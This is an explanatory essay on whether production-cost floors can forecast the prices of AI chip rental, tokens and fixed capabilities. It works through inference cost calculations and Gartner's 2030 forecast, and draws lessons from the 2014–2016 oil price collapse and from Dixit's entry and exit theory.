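# Are production costs a reliable guide to future prices of AI compute and inference?

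## What a cost floor claims, and the three prices it is applied to

A cost floor is a level, calculated from production costs, below which forecasters expect a price not to fall, or at least not to stay. The idea is familiar from oil and electricity, and forecasters now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Running an AI model takes specialised chips, buildings to house them and a lot of electricity, and training the model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If nobody can keep selling AI for less than all this costs, forecasters can add up the costs to estimate how cheap AI will become. The price also matters outside the industry because it affects who can use which capabilities, and when.

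Prices in autumn 2026 fit this reasoning badly. In November the monthly rents of Nvidia chips at providers outside the largest cloud companies rose by 4.4% for the A100, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the B200, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). That month the average price of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, fell by 39%.

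So the input became more expensive while the product became cheaper. On Nvidia's 17 November earnings call, interim chief executive Colette Kress said that cheaper tokens led customers to use so many more of them that demand for chips rose, according to *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (东方财富网, 2026). Nvidia has an interest in that explanation, but it is perfectly possible. Seeing why requires distinguishing three prices.

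### Three prices

The price of compute is what it costs to rent an AI chip for one hour. The price per token is what a provider charges for a million tokens. The price of a fixed capability is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given level of performance, such as a certain score on a programming test.

Suppose a chip rents for $2.00 an hour, and a model running on it generates one million tokens in that hour. A provider that charges only the cost of compute sells those tokens for $2.00. A year later, the same chip rents for $3.00, and developers have released two new models. The small one matches the old model on every test and generates six million tokens an hour. The large one solves harder problems but generates only half a million.

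| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute, per chip-hour | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Million tokens from the cheapest model as good as the old one | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Million tokens from the best model on sale | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Average million tokens, if the small model writes 80% of them | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| Average million tokens, if the small model writes 50% of them | $2.00 | $3.25 |

Compute has gone up by half and the old capability now costs a quarter of what it did. The average token has become cheaper or dearer depending on which model customers happen to choose. (The saving on the old capability also assumes that the small model needs no more tokens than the old one for the same job. If it needs four times as many, the saving is gone.)

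The November figures have this ambiguity. Customers bought 79% more tokens than in October and spent 8% more, which is roughly consistent with a 39% fall in the average price. EconoTimes interprets the fall as a sign of sharper price competition. But it also lists higher use of Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, and developers usually give the "Flash" label to their smaller, cheaper models. If customers shifted towards cheaper models, the average would fall even if no provider had cut its prices.

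The price per token and the price of a given capability can also diverge for years. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected token prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted the models into tiers by price. In the flagship tier, where a million input tokens cost more than $5, a steady exponential decline explains about 3% of the variation, so there is hardly any trend. Yet by February 2025, a Google model that cost $0.10 per million input tokens outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4, which had cost $30 in March 2023, on most benchmarks. Buyers who always chose the best model therefore saw little price decline, even as the 2023 standard of performance became far cheaper.

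Even the price of compute, which looks like the simplest of the three, depends on who measures it and how. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. An owner whose costs were $3.00 an hour would be making a loss by the first measure and a profit by the second. The price also depends on the chip. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the week to 28 November the B200 rose by 4.7% while the newer, more expensive B300 fell by 5.7%.

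### Cash cost, full cost and break-even price

"Cost," like "price," can refer to several different numbers. In an example with invented but plausible figures, a machine costs $40,000 to buy and $0.50 per running hour for electricity and operation. The owner rents it out for 8,000 hours a year, expects it to last four years with no resale value, and could earn 10% a year by investing the money elsewhere.

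The cash cost is the cost the owner avoids by switching the machine off, here $0.50 an hour. The full cost adds the purchase of the machine and a normal return on the money invested. With a purchase price K, H paid hours a year, a life of T years, a return r and a cash cost c, the formula is:

full cost per hour = c + (K ÷ H) × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

The last part spreads the $40,000 over four equal yearly payments that also yield the 10%. Each payment is $12,619, or $1.58 per paid hour, which brings the full cost to $2.08.

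When the rent is between $0.50 and $2.08 an hour, the owner keeps running the machine but does not buy another. Suppose the rent drops to $1.20. The owner regrets the purchase, but the $40,000 is gone whether or not the machine runs. Running it brings in $0.70 an hour more than the cost of electricity and operation, or $5,600 a year.

That second decision depends on the break-even price, the price at which a new investment just recovers its full cost. On the day of purchase, the break-even price equals the machine's full cost of $2.08 an hour. The two can later differ, because the break-even price depends on the best machine now on sale, while the old machine's full cost depends on what its owner paid. Suppose next year's model costs the same to buy and run but does twice the work. It breaks even at $2.08 an hour, and at that rent a customer will pay at most $1.04 an hour for the old machine.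 That still covers the old machine's cash cost, so its owner keeps renting it out at half its full cost. A forecaster who had put a floor of $2.08 under its rent would be wrong by a factor of two, even though every figure in the original calculation was correct.

For tokens, the cash cost also depends on whether the provider owns or rents its chips. A provider that owns its chips has a cash cost of electricity and operation. A provider that rents chips by the hour can return them, so its cash cost is the whole rent, including whatever the chips' owner earns above full cost. In the example, producing the same tokens on the same machine has a cash cost of $0.50 an hour for a provider that owns it and $2.08 for one that rents it. Training is like the purchase of the machine. Du treats it as a sunk cost of between $1 million and $400 million, which the developer spends before selling any tokens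 and cannot recover by selling fewer.

### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose an analyst works out that a million tokens from some model cost $1.00 to produce. One reader concludes that the price will never be $0.60. Another forecasts a price of $1.00 in 2030. A third sees a current price of $5.00 and concludes that it cannot last. All three would say they are reasoning from a cost floor, but they are making different claims.

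The reader who rules out $0.60 assumes that price cannot fall below cost. This is fairly safe if "cost" means cash cost, since an owner who loses money on every hour of operation can stop, though a seller may be bound by contract to deliver or may accept losses for a time to win customers. If "cost" means full cost, price can fall below it whenever equipment is already in place, as the $1.20 rent showed. Full cost is still a limit in a weaker sense, because price cannot stay below the full cost of new equipment while customers need new equipment.

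The reader with the 2030 forecast treats cost as a destination, the level at which price will settle. Calling $5.00 unsustainable treats cost as a ceiling: price cannot stay above it, because rivals will enter and undercut the seller. (It is odd to hear a ceiling described as a floor, but the reasoning comes from the same calculation and people slide from one to the other without noticing.)

The destination claim is the most demanding, because it holds only if price can't stay below or above cost. Evidence against the bound or the ceiling is therefore also evidence against the destination. The reverse isn't always true, because a well-protected sole seller can keep its price far above cost for decades, which contradicts the destination but not the bound.

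An example from Du's data shows how easily the claims are confused. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Early in 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered a model of the same kind, R1, for $0.55. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, since no firm could have sold such a model profitably at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive to run. This is persuasive as an account of the price ceiling, because a rival's entry put pressure on a high price. But inferring DeepSeek's cost from its price assumes that DeepSeek did not sell below cost, and it could have charged $0.55 at a loss to gain users.

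### The case for reasoning from cost

Textbook economics has a good argument that price tends towards cost, and critics sometimes underrate it. Suppose many firms rent out identical chips, and none is large enough to move the price alone. If the rent is above full cost, owners earn more than they could elsewhere, so they and others buy more machines, and the added supply lowers the rent. If the rent is below full cost, nobody replaces machines as they wear out, and the shrinking supply raises the rent. No firm has to know the industry's costs or aim at a particular price.

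When costs differ between firms, the long-run price in a competitive market equals the full cost of the last supplier needed to meet demand. Suppose that three groups of firms can each supply 100,000 chips, at full costs of $1.80, $2.08 and $2.60 an hour, because some have cheaper electricity than others. If customers want 250,000 chips, the third group is needed, and it will not invest for less than $2.60, so the rent settles there. The first group then earns $0.80 an hour above its own full cost for as long as nobody else can get power as cheaply. If customers wanted only 150,000 chips, the last supplier needed would belong to the second group, and the rent would settle at $2.08 even though no firm's costs had changed. A forecaster who uses the industry's average cost, or the costs of the most efficient firm, will therefore miss the price even where the theory holds exactly, and one who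 ignores demand will not know which firm's costs to use.

Parts of the AI market resemble a textbook competitive market. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download, and many firms sell access to the same one. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September 2026 by a company that sells chip price data, cites eighteen to twenty-two providers for several popular open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Even there, the most expensive provider charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest for output tokens from the same model. Part of the gap reflects differences in reliability, spare capacity and the numerical precision at which providers run the model. Still, when prices for one model vary this much, any single estimate of what its tokens cost to produce is at best a rough guide to what a given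 customer will pay.

### What has to be true

The textbook argument rests on four conditions, and each claim needs a different selection of them.

Free entry means that a newcomer can set up at about the same cost as the firms already in the market. Only the ceiling requires free entry. The lower bound holds because owners can switch off unprofitable machines, whether or not anyone else can enter.

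Whether cost acts as a ceiling on prices, or as the level they move toward, depends on how long supply has had to adjust, because chips, power connections and buildings take time to arrive. Asked on the November call how Nvidia allocates scarce chips, Kress talked about land, power and data-centre buildings. The weaker form of the bound also depends on time, because existing machines can keep rents below the full cost of new ones until enough of the old ones wear out or demand outgrows them.

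The condition that technology is known is the hardest to meet when forecasting AI prices. Using a floor calculated from today's models and chips to predict prices in five years assumes that nobody finds a cheaper method. Du describes a DeepSeek model that has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which cuts the computation per token about eighteenfold. A floor that assumed every parameter was in use would have been too high by roughly that factor. Such a discovery makes the calculated floor less reliable as a lower bound on future prices and as an estimate of where they will settle. The floor still works as a ceiling, and the ceiling falls if rivals can copy the method.

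The remaining condition is that costs do not depend on the price, but for AI compute they do. Chips are the largest cost of renting out chips, and in the three months to 25 October 2026 Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%. Much of a chip owner's cost is therefore Nvidia's profit. If rents fell far enough to deter buyers, Nvidia could charge much less and still cover its direct costs. If it did, the floor would fall below the level calculated from its old prices.

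The assumed lifetime of a machine also depends on the price, but here a higher price lowers the full cost. Owners scrap a machine when its rent no longer covers its cash cost, so high rents keep old machines in use and spread the purchase price over more years. In the example above, the full cost is $3.38 an hour if the machine lasts two years and $1.65 if it lasts six. Ornn's estimates for the A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020, suggest that a six-year life is plausible. They put the hourly price for a five-year contract at 80% of the price for one month, though the design will be more than eleven years old when the contract ends. These are analysts' estimates, not offers that a customer could accept. Still, a forecaster who had assumed a four-year life would already have written the chip off.

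Other industries have tested each of these claims for much longer than AI has. Oil producers test the claim that cost is a lower bound on price, since they keep pumping at prices too low to pay for a new well. Solar power tests the assumption of known technology, because its costs fell below the minimums that modellers had written into their projections. The steep fall in the price of a fixed AI capability tests the same assumption. The rise in chip rents during 2026 tests the claim that cost is also a ceiling on price, and in particular how long new suppliers take to enter the market. The profit margins of AI developers show what happens when entry is hard as well as slow. For exhaustible resources such as oil and copper, economic theory itself predicts a price that stays above the cost of extraction, though where a substitute exists, its cost may set a ceiling.

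## How the cost of a token is calculated

The calculation of a cost floor for tokens starts with a single chip. An analyst divides what the chip costs per hour by the number of tokens it produces in that hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chip ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

hourly cost of the chip = annualised purchase price ÷ 8,760 + electricity + operation

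Utilisation is the chip's actual output over a year as a share of what it could produce at full load, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. This formula spreads the purchase price over all hours and uses utilisation to account for the idle ones, which is equivalent to spreading the price over paid hours only, as the earlier formula for full cost did.

### A worked example

This example uses a chip that costs $40,000, lasts five years and draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. Its owner wants a 10% return and pays $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. These inputs are illustrative, but the chip price and electricity tariff are realistic. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $40,000 for Nvidia's B200 and calls $0.08 a typical data-centre tariff.

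Five yearly payments of $10,552 repay the $40,000 with a 10% return, which comes to $1.20 an hour. Electricity adds $0.12 an hour (1.5 × $0.08). Before other operating costs, the chip costs $1.32 an hour. If it produces 1,000 tokens a second, it makes 3.6 million an hour at full load.

| What counts as cost | Calculation | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity only | $0.12 ÷ 3.6 | $0.03 |
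| Capital and electricity, full load | $1.32 ÷ 3.6 | $0.37 |
| Capital and electricity, 30% utilisation | $1.32 ÷ (3.6 × 0.30) | $1.22 |

The calculated cost of a token on the same chip can therefore vary by a factor of nearly 40. The $0.03 is roughly the cash cost, and the $1.22 is the full cost if the chip is busy 30% of the time. A forecaster who says that tokens "cost $0.37" is assuming that the chip is always busy.

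### Checking the inputs

The hourly figure leaves out the server around the chip, the network, the building and the staff. Two fuller estimates suggest how much these omissions matter. In *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that owning a B300, the B200's successor, costs a large cloud company $2.26 an hour, 71% more than in the example. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 servers costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt, or about $1.46 an hour for a chip that takes up 1.5 kilowatts of that capacity.

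So careful analysts can differ by half on the hourly cost. With the B300 figure, the example's $0.37 at full load becomes $0.63.

The electricity-only figure holds up better. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the running costs of a one-gigawatt data centre at $0.9 billion a year, against $38 billion to build and equip it. The running costs come to about $0.15 an hour for 1.5 kilowatts, close to the example's $0.12. *Photons = Tokens*, a 2026 paper that draws on Epoch AI's measurements, gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, or $0.01 to $0.16 per million tokens at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. The example's chip uses about 0.0004 watt-hours per token, which is within that range.

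The figure of 1,000 tokens a second needs the most scrutiny, because the chip alone doesn't determine it. DeepSeek published figures for its own service in early 2025. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), the service generated 168 billion output tokens in a day and cost $87,072 to run, assuming $2 per chip-hour. That implies about 1,800 chips, each producing roughly 1,070 output tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens a second for a model of the same family. Both results seem to support the figure in the example.

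The SemiAnalysis test used requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and the 982 figure counts both, so only about 110 of those tokens were output. SemiAnalysis calculates a cost of $0.34 per million tokens, but assigning the whole cost to the output tokens raises it to $3.10. The same calculation with DeepSeek's figures gives $0.52. Two correct figures for "the cost per million tokens" of nearly the same model can thus differ by a factor of nine. Much of the difference comes from how long the prompts were and how fast each user received an answer.

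### Why output tokens cost more than input tokens

To process a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and then do arithmetic with them. All the input tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process thousands of them each time it fetches the parameters. It has to generate output tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it, and it has to fetch the parameters again for every step.

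Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, built a model of what this costs. His inputs for Nvidia's H100 and for Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, show the size of the problem. At two bytes per parameter the model takes up 140 gigabytes, and fetching that much takes about 57 milliseconds of chip time at the speed Erdil assumes an H100 can sustain. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.2 milliseconds. With a single user, then, the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time, and at $2 per chip-hour a million output tokens cost about $31. If the arithmetic units were always busy, the same tokens would cost $0.11. (The model is too big for one H100, but splitting it between two leaves the total chip time unchanged.)

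Batching closes most of this gap. The provider handles many users' requests at once, so each fetch of the parameters yields one new token for every user in the batch. Cost per token falls in proportion to batch size until the arithmetic takes as long as the fetching, which happens at about 280 users on these figures. Beyond that point, a larger batch makes users wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

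Providers rarely use a chip's full arithmetic capacity when they generate output tokens at typical speeds. Erdil estimates that the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 17% of that capacity when it writes output at a typical speed, and probably 50% or more when it reads input. Input tokens should therefore cost about a third as much as output tokens, and he notes that OpenAI priced GPT-4o at about this ratio. In *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) fitted equations to response times on H100 and B200 chips and also found that arithmetic limits the reading of input while memory bandwidth limits the writing of output.

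### Faster answers cost more

At 57 milliseconds per step, each user receives about 18 tokens a second. A provider can increase this speed by splitting the model across more chips, so that each chip fetches a smaller part. But the chips then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, which takes longer with more chips. They also exchange more data when there are more users in the batch. Going faster therefore means serving fewer users at once, which leaves more of the arithmetic capacity idle.

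Erdil's model finds the cheapest arrangement at each speed. For Llama 3 70B at 83 tokens a second per user, that is 13 chips serving 136 requests at once, at $0.70 per million tokens, more than six times the $0.11 for arithmetic alone. Adding chips raises speed only up to a point. With the parameters stored in one byte each and a faster way of generating text, described below, the maximum is 189 tokens a second on 24 chips, and a twenty-fifth chip would reduce it.

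Measured costs also rise steeply with speed. In SemiAnalysis's test on the H200, a million tokens cost $0.24 when each user received 30 tokens a second, $0.34 at 50, $0.52 at 75 and $1.36 at 100. Slightly more than tripling the speed made the tokens almost six times as expensive.

The choice of chip matters even more at high speeds. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* compares the H100 with the GB300 NVL72, a system that links 72 newer chips closely together. The new system costs its owner about twice as much per chip each hour, $2.31 against $1.17. But at 40 tokens a second per user, it produces a million tokens for $0.08, compared with $1.19 on the H100. At 99 tokens a second, the costs are $0.29 and $13.92. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since for some set-ups SemiAnalysis divides the cost by only those chips that do one part of the job, but the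 artefact would have to be very large for a price floor calculated from the H100 to hold.

Erdil's paper also shows that a calculated minimum can be too high. His model of ordinary text generation could not match the performance of the leading provider of Llama 3 70B, even when he assumed parameters stored in one byte each. He concluded that the provider must be using speculative decoding or something like it. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step, which cuts the time per token by about half in his model. His hardware figures and mathematics were sound, but the minimum he calculated applied to only one way of generating text.

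### Long prompts and long answers

As a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for every token and reads them all back each time it writes a new one. Each user's results are separate, so batching can't spread this reading across users. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, which stores about 360 kilobytes per token. With a 100,000-token prompt, the chips read 36 gigabytes for every output token. At $2 per chip-hour, this reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens.

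This figure depends heavily on model design. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the store to about 60 kilobytes per token, a sixth as much, but does more arithmetic as a result. In Erdil's model, DeepSeek-V3's long-prompt costs are roughly six times lower when it runs at slow speeds.

Long answers have the same effect, because the store grows as the model writes. *SnowballCost* (Feng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured answers of up to a million tokens. On vLLM, a widely used program for running models, a million-token answer took 1.80 times as long as a straight-line projection from a 131,000-token answer. When 1% of requests had such long answers, they kept the machines busy about 100 times as long as the ordinary traffic they arrived with. Providers charge the same price for the last token as for the first, so above some length a request costs more to serve than it earns, and a provider can sell tokens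 at a loss without having decided to.

### Idle chips

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, looked at more than fifteen public AI cost calculators and found that they either ask the user to guess utilisation or assume full load. He then measured it by running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on one H100 at a cloud price of $6.98 an hour and sending it requests of 512 input and 256 output tokens at different rates.

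| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 |
| 5 | $1.54 |
| 10 | $0.79 |
| 25 | $0.37 |
| 100 | $0.31 |

At one request a second, the chip generated about 255 tokens a second out of a possible 6,238, a utilisation of 4%. Each token cost 24 times as much as at full load, which matches the formula. The standard monitoring tool can hide this because it measures the share of time in which the chip is doing any work, and that share can be high even when the chip is serving one user instead of hundreds.

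Services can't really run at full load either. At the cheapest setting, one user in a hundred waited several seconds for the first word. Patil then required that 99% of requests get their first token within 300 milliseconds and later tokens at intervals of no more than 50 milliseconds. This raised the lowest achievable cost by 18% for the Llama model and by 91% for Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model. His absolute figures are probably too high for most real services, because he switched off the reuse of results from earlier prompts. Load should still affect the cost of those services, since an idle chip costs the same with or without this reuse.

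*Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), from the medical software company Winning Health, found a smaller effect over a narrower range. The team ran 2,993 medical requests through the company's own model on two chips. Raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the running time from 2,034 seconds to 774 and the cost from $0.89 to $0.34. The tests started at 8 requests, which already partly filled the batch, so they missed the range where cost falls fastest.

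These measurements mean that cost depends on price in another way. A provider that cuts its price may win enough customers to fill its chips, which would lower its cost per token. If traffic rose from 5 requests a second to 25, the rent on Patil's chip could be covered at a quarter of the earlier price. Someone who had calculated the price floor at the old level of traffic would wrongly conclude that the provider was selling at a loss.

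### How much better chips can get

All of this concerns today's chips. Over ten years, physics might provide a firmer floor on prices, since every operation uses some energy and energy costs money. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the limit on energy efficiency for CMOS, the technology used in practically all current chips.

Ho and colleagues added up the energy used to switch transistors and the energy used to charge the wires between them. For switching, there is a physical minimum energy for irreversibly erasing one bit of information. Reliable operation needs perhaps 10 to 100 times more, and a single multiplication of 4-bit numbers takes somewhere between 30 and 3,000 switches. The energy used to charge the wires depends on their length and the voltage. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from a plausible range for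 each quantity and obtained a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Converted to 16-bit operations, the measure they used for the H100, this is about 207 times that chip's efficiency.

The standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining improvement could be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The B200 has already achieved a little of it, which leaves 130-fold. Zheng and colleagues find that the energy per operation has fallen by about 31% a year. At that rate, the remaining improvement would last until around 2037, give or take four years.

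Prices are very far from this energy limit. If the example's chip became 130 times more efficient, its electricity would cost about $0.0003 per million tokens. Electricity is also a minor expense today. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of power for an H100 cost about $3,000, when the chip sold for $30,000. They point out that the energy limit would set a minimum cost for computing if chips became almost free and electricity stayed at its present price.

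The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Ho and colleagues mostly counted the wires inside the arithmetic unit, but generating output tokens consists largely of moving data in from memory. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the energy for one operation at 0.1 to 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the logic alone and 10 to 100 for the whole system, with memory traffic accounting for much of the difference. Ho and colleagues also left out designs that could use less energy than ordinary chips, such as reversible circuits, which recover part of the energy, and computing inside the memory itself.

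### Why a limit per operation is not a limit per capability

Even a perfectly known energy limit would say little about the price of a fixed capability. The energy needed for a task is a product of three factors:

energy per task = energy per operation × operations per token × tokens per task

Ho and colleagues bound the energy per operation. Developers can keep reducing the other two factors after chips stop improving, and evidence suggests they have been doing so quickly.

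The number of operations per token depends on how many of the model's parameters each token uses. Patil tested a model that has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. At full load, running it cost $0.21 per million output tokens, compared with $0.24 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model stored at the same precision.

Zhuang and colleagues' medical test shows how much the number of tokens affects cost. Their version 3.0 model, which reasons at length before answering, wrote 3.4 million tokens, cost $3.47 and scored 69.6. Version 3.5, which has a similar number of parameters, wrote 0.8 million tokens for the same requests on identical chips. It cost $0.34, or 90% less, and scored 76.2. The comparison somewhat favors the newer model because it ran with three times as many simultaneous requests and the team built both models.

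*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) measures the combined effect of better chips and better models on local devices. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold in 16 months, with chips contributing a factor of 5.9 and models a factor of 3.0. The improvement from models needed no change in the energy per operation, so the physical limit on that energy does not constrain it.

### Gartner's forecast for 2030

In March 2026 the market research firm Gartner (2026) published what is probably the best-known forecast of this kind, predicting that running a model with one trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. A 90% fall over five years is about 37% a year, so a million tokens costing $1.00 in 2025 would cost $0.63 in 2026, $0.40 in 2027 and $0.10 in 2030. Forecast costs were considerably higher in Gartner's scenarios with a mixture of the chips in use than in its scenarios with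 the newest chips.

Gartner expects the savings to come from better chips and infrastructure, better model design, fuller use of chips, hardware specialised for running models, and moving some work to users' devices. Zheng and colleagues find that the price of computation on new chips has been falling by 30% a year for 16-bit operations and by 41% a year at the lowest precision each chip supports. Over five years, those rates alone would cut the price by 83% and 93%. If chips keep to this trend, Gartner's figure leaves little room for the other improvements, so the forecast looks cautious.

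Gartner says that providers will not pass all of the savings on to business customers, so it doesn't assume that prices will settle at cost. Readers who quote the 90% figure as a price forecast are making that assumption themselves.

The forecast also holds the size of the model constant, but few buyers care about size. By 2030, a much smaller model may be able to do what a trillion-parameter model could do in 2025, and the cost of that work would then have fallen by far more than 90%. For someone who wants the best agent available in 2030, the cost per task may fall by much less, or rise. Gartner estimates that agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. If tokens cost a tenth of what they did in 2025, a task given to an agent in 2030 would cost between half and three times as much as it did with a chatbot in 2025.

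## Oil break-even prices, and why producers sell below cost

Nobody can check Gartner's forecast until 2030, but oil analysts have forecast prices from production costs for decades, and the outcomes are on record. The fall in the oil price from 2014 to 2016 is a useful test because analysts had said beforehand how low they thought the price could go, and why.

### The floor that analysts expected

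Brent crude, the main international benchmark, averaged between $108 and $112 a barrel in each year from 2011 to 2013. Many analysts thought marginal cost, the full cost of the last supplier needed to meet demand, would hold the price near that level. Mackenzie (2012) reported that Bernstein, a research firm that surveys the 50 largest listed producers, put marginal cost at $92 a barrel for 2011. The University of Texas's Bureau of Economic Geology calculated in 2013 that a sample of state-owned oil companies needed $83 to $100 a barrel on average to break even.

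Sen (2013), in *Shale Plays*, argued that shale "could put a floor on the oil price". Shale oil, which drillers release from dense rock by fracturing it with water and sand, was the main source of new supply. Sen accepted that shale wells could in theory break even at $50 to $75 a barrel, but some companies needed more than $90 once they had paid for land, pipelines and test drilling. She argued that they would stop investing if Brent stayed below $90, and pointed out that some companies had quickly abandoned drilling rigs when the price dipped in 2012.

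In a 2012 column in Arab News, the Reuters analyst John Kemp pointed out that US natural gas prices had fallen below supposed cost floors of $6, $4 and then $2 per million British thermal units, while producers barely cut output. He still thought $90 to $100 a barrel was a reasonable estimate of the long-run marginal cost of oil outside North America.

By 22 December 2014 Brent had fallen to $62.12 a barrel. *Oil prices likely to rebound in second half of 2015* (Samanta and Vedala, 2014) reported a Reuters poll of 30 economists and analysts, who expected low prices to slow shale production, which would lead to a recovery. One of them, Natalie Rampono of the bank ANZ, put the floor at $60. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), in a forecast republished by Caspian Barrel, was more cautious about 2015 but expected a strong rebound in 2016. The table compares these forecasts with the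 annual averages in *Crude Oil Prices* (2026) from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

| Brent, dollars per barrel | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast in the Reuters poll | 74.00 | 80.30 |
| EIA forecast | 57.58 | 75.00 |
| Price on 22 December 2014, if it had not changed | 62.12 | 62.12 |
| Actual average | 52.32 | 43.64 |

The poll's average was 41% too high for 2015 and 84% too high for 2016. Even the lowest individual forecast for 2015, $59, was too high. A forecast of no change in price, which requires no knowledge of oil costs, would have been more accurate than the poll in both years. According to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2016), Brent averaged $31 in January 2016. That was its lowest monthly average since 2003 and about half of ANZ's floor.

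### Why the oil kept flowing

Kleinberg, Paltsev and colleagues (2016), in *Tight Oil Development Economics*, traced much of the error to analysts' use of the wrong cost. In mid-2014 a company needed $60 to $90 a barrel to justify opening a new shale field, $50 to $70 to justify another well in a field that already had roads and pipelines, and less than $15, which is close to the cash cost, to pump one more barrel from an existing well. A price of $40 was therefore too low to justify a new field, but it still left at least $25 a barrel above the cost of pumping from an existing well.

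The higher break-even prices did predict the fall in drilling. Nysveen and Wei (2015) reported in *Cost deflation and the effect on 2015 breakeven prices* that the number of rigs drilling on land in the US halved between December 2014 and June 2015. Analysts had expected production to fall soon afterwards, because a shale well loses around 60% of its output in its first year.

However, a field's output declines much more slowly than a new well's. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a company that drills one well a month for four years and then stops. Most of its wells are by then past their steepest decline, so the field's output falls only 28% in the first year, 16% in the second and 12% in the third. After three years the field still produces 53% of what it did when drilling stopped, whereas a single new well would be down to 24%. The field declines faster if the company had been speeding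 up its drilling just before it stopped. Meanwhile, offshore projects that companies had started years earlier, when prices were high, were just beginning to produce, and those in the Gulf of Mexico added substantial output during the collapse.

Debt gave companies another reason to keep pumping. Many had borrowed to expand, and they needed cash for interest payments even if their wells would never repay what they cost. Mlada (2017), in *North American Shale breakeven prices*, estimated that shale companies' investment exceeded their cash from operations by $16 billion in the first quarter of 2015, and that the gap closed only in the third quarter of 2016. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a company under pressure from lenders may choose projects that bring in cash quickly, even if they reduce the total value it gets from the field.

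Hedges, contracts that fix a price in advance, also delayed the adjustment. Sen found that US independents had fixed average prices of about $96 a barrel for 2012 and $97.50 for 2013. Such a contract typically pays the producer the difference between the fixed price and the market price whether or not it pumps any oil, so it does not in itself justify running a loss-making well. But the payments give a company money for interest and further drilling that it would otherwise lack.

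### Waiting before closing, and before investing

Some owners rationally keep producing even when the price is below their cash cost. Suppose a well costs $40 a barrel to run and oil sells for $35. Next year the price will be either $60 or $20, with equal probability, and reopening a closed well costs $12 a barrel.

- An owner who closes the well now loses nothing this year. If the price rises to $60, reopening brings in $8 a barrel after costs, so closing is worth $4 on average.
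- An owner who keeps pumping loses $5 this year. If the price rises, the well earns $20, and if it falls, the owner closes the well then. That is worth $10 on average, or $5 after this year's loss.

Pumping at a loss is therefore slightly better than closing. If next year's price were certain to be $40, the average of the two possible prices, closing would be better, because pumping would lose $5 now and earn nothing later. The owner is in effect paying $5 to still be in business if the price recovers.

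Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, solved the general problem for a price that moves randomly. If w is the running cost, k the cost of entering the business, l the cost of leaving it and ρ the interest rate, then

entry price > w + ρk

exit price < w − ρl

Suppliers with a running cost of $1.00, an entry cost of $4.00, free exit, an interest rate of 2.5% and annual price swings of about 10% have a full cost of $1.10. According to Dixit's equations, firms enter only when the price reaches $1.47 and leave only when it falls to $0.77. Between those prices, existing firms stay and no new ones join, so the price can be 30% below full cost, or 33% above it, without changing the number of suppliers. Larger price swings widen the gap between the entry and exit prices. Dixit (1992) later argued in *Investment and Hysteresis* that real firms behave this way, absorbing operating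 losses for long periods and waiting for prices well above full cost before they invest.

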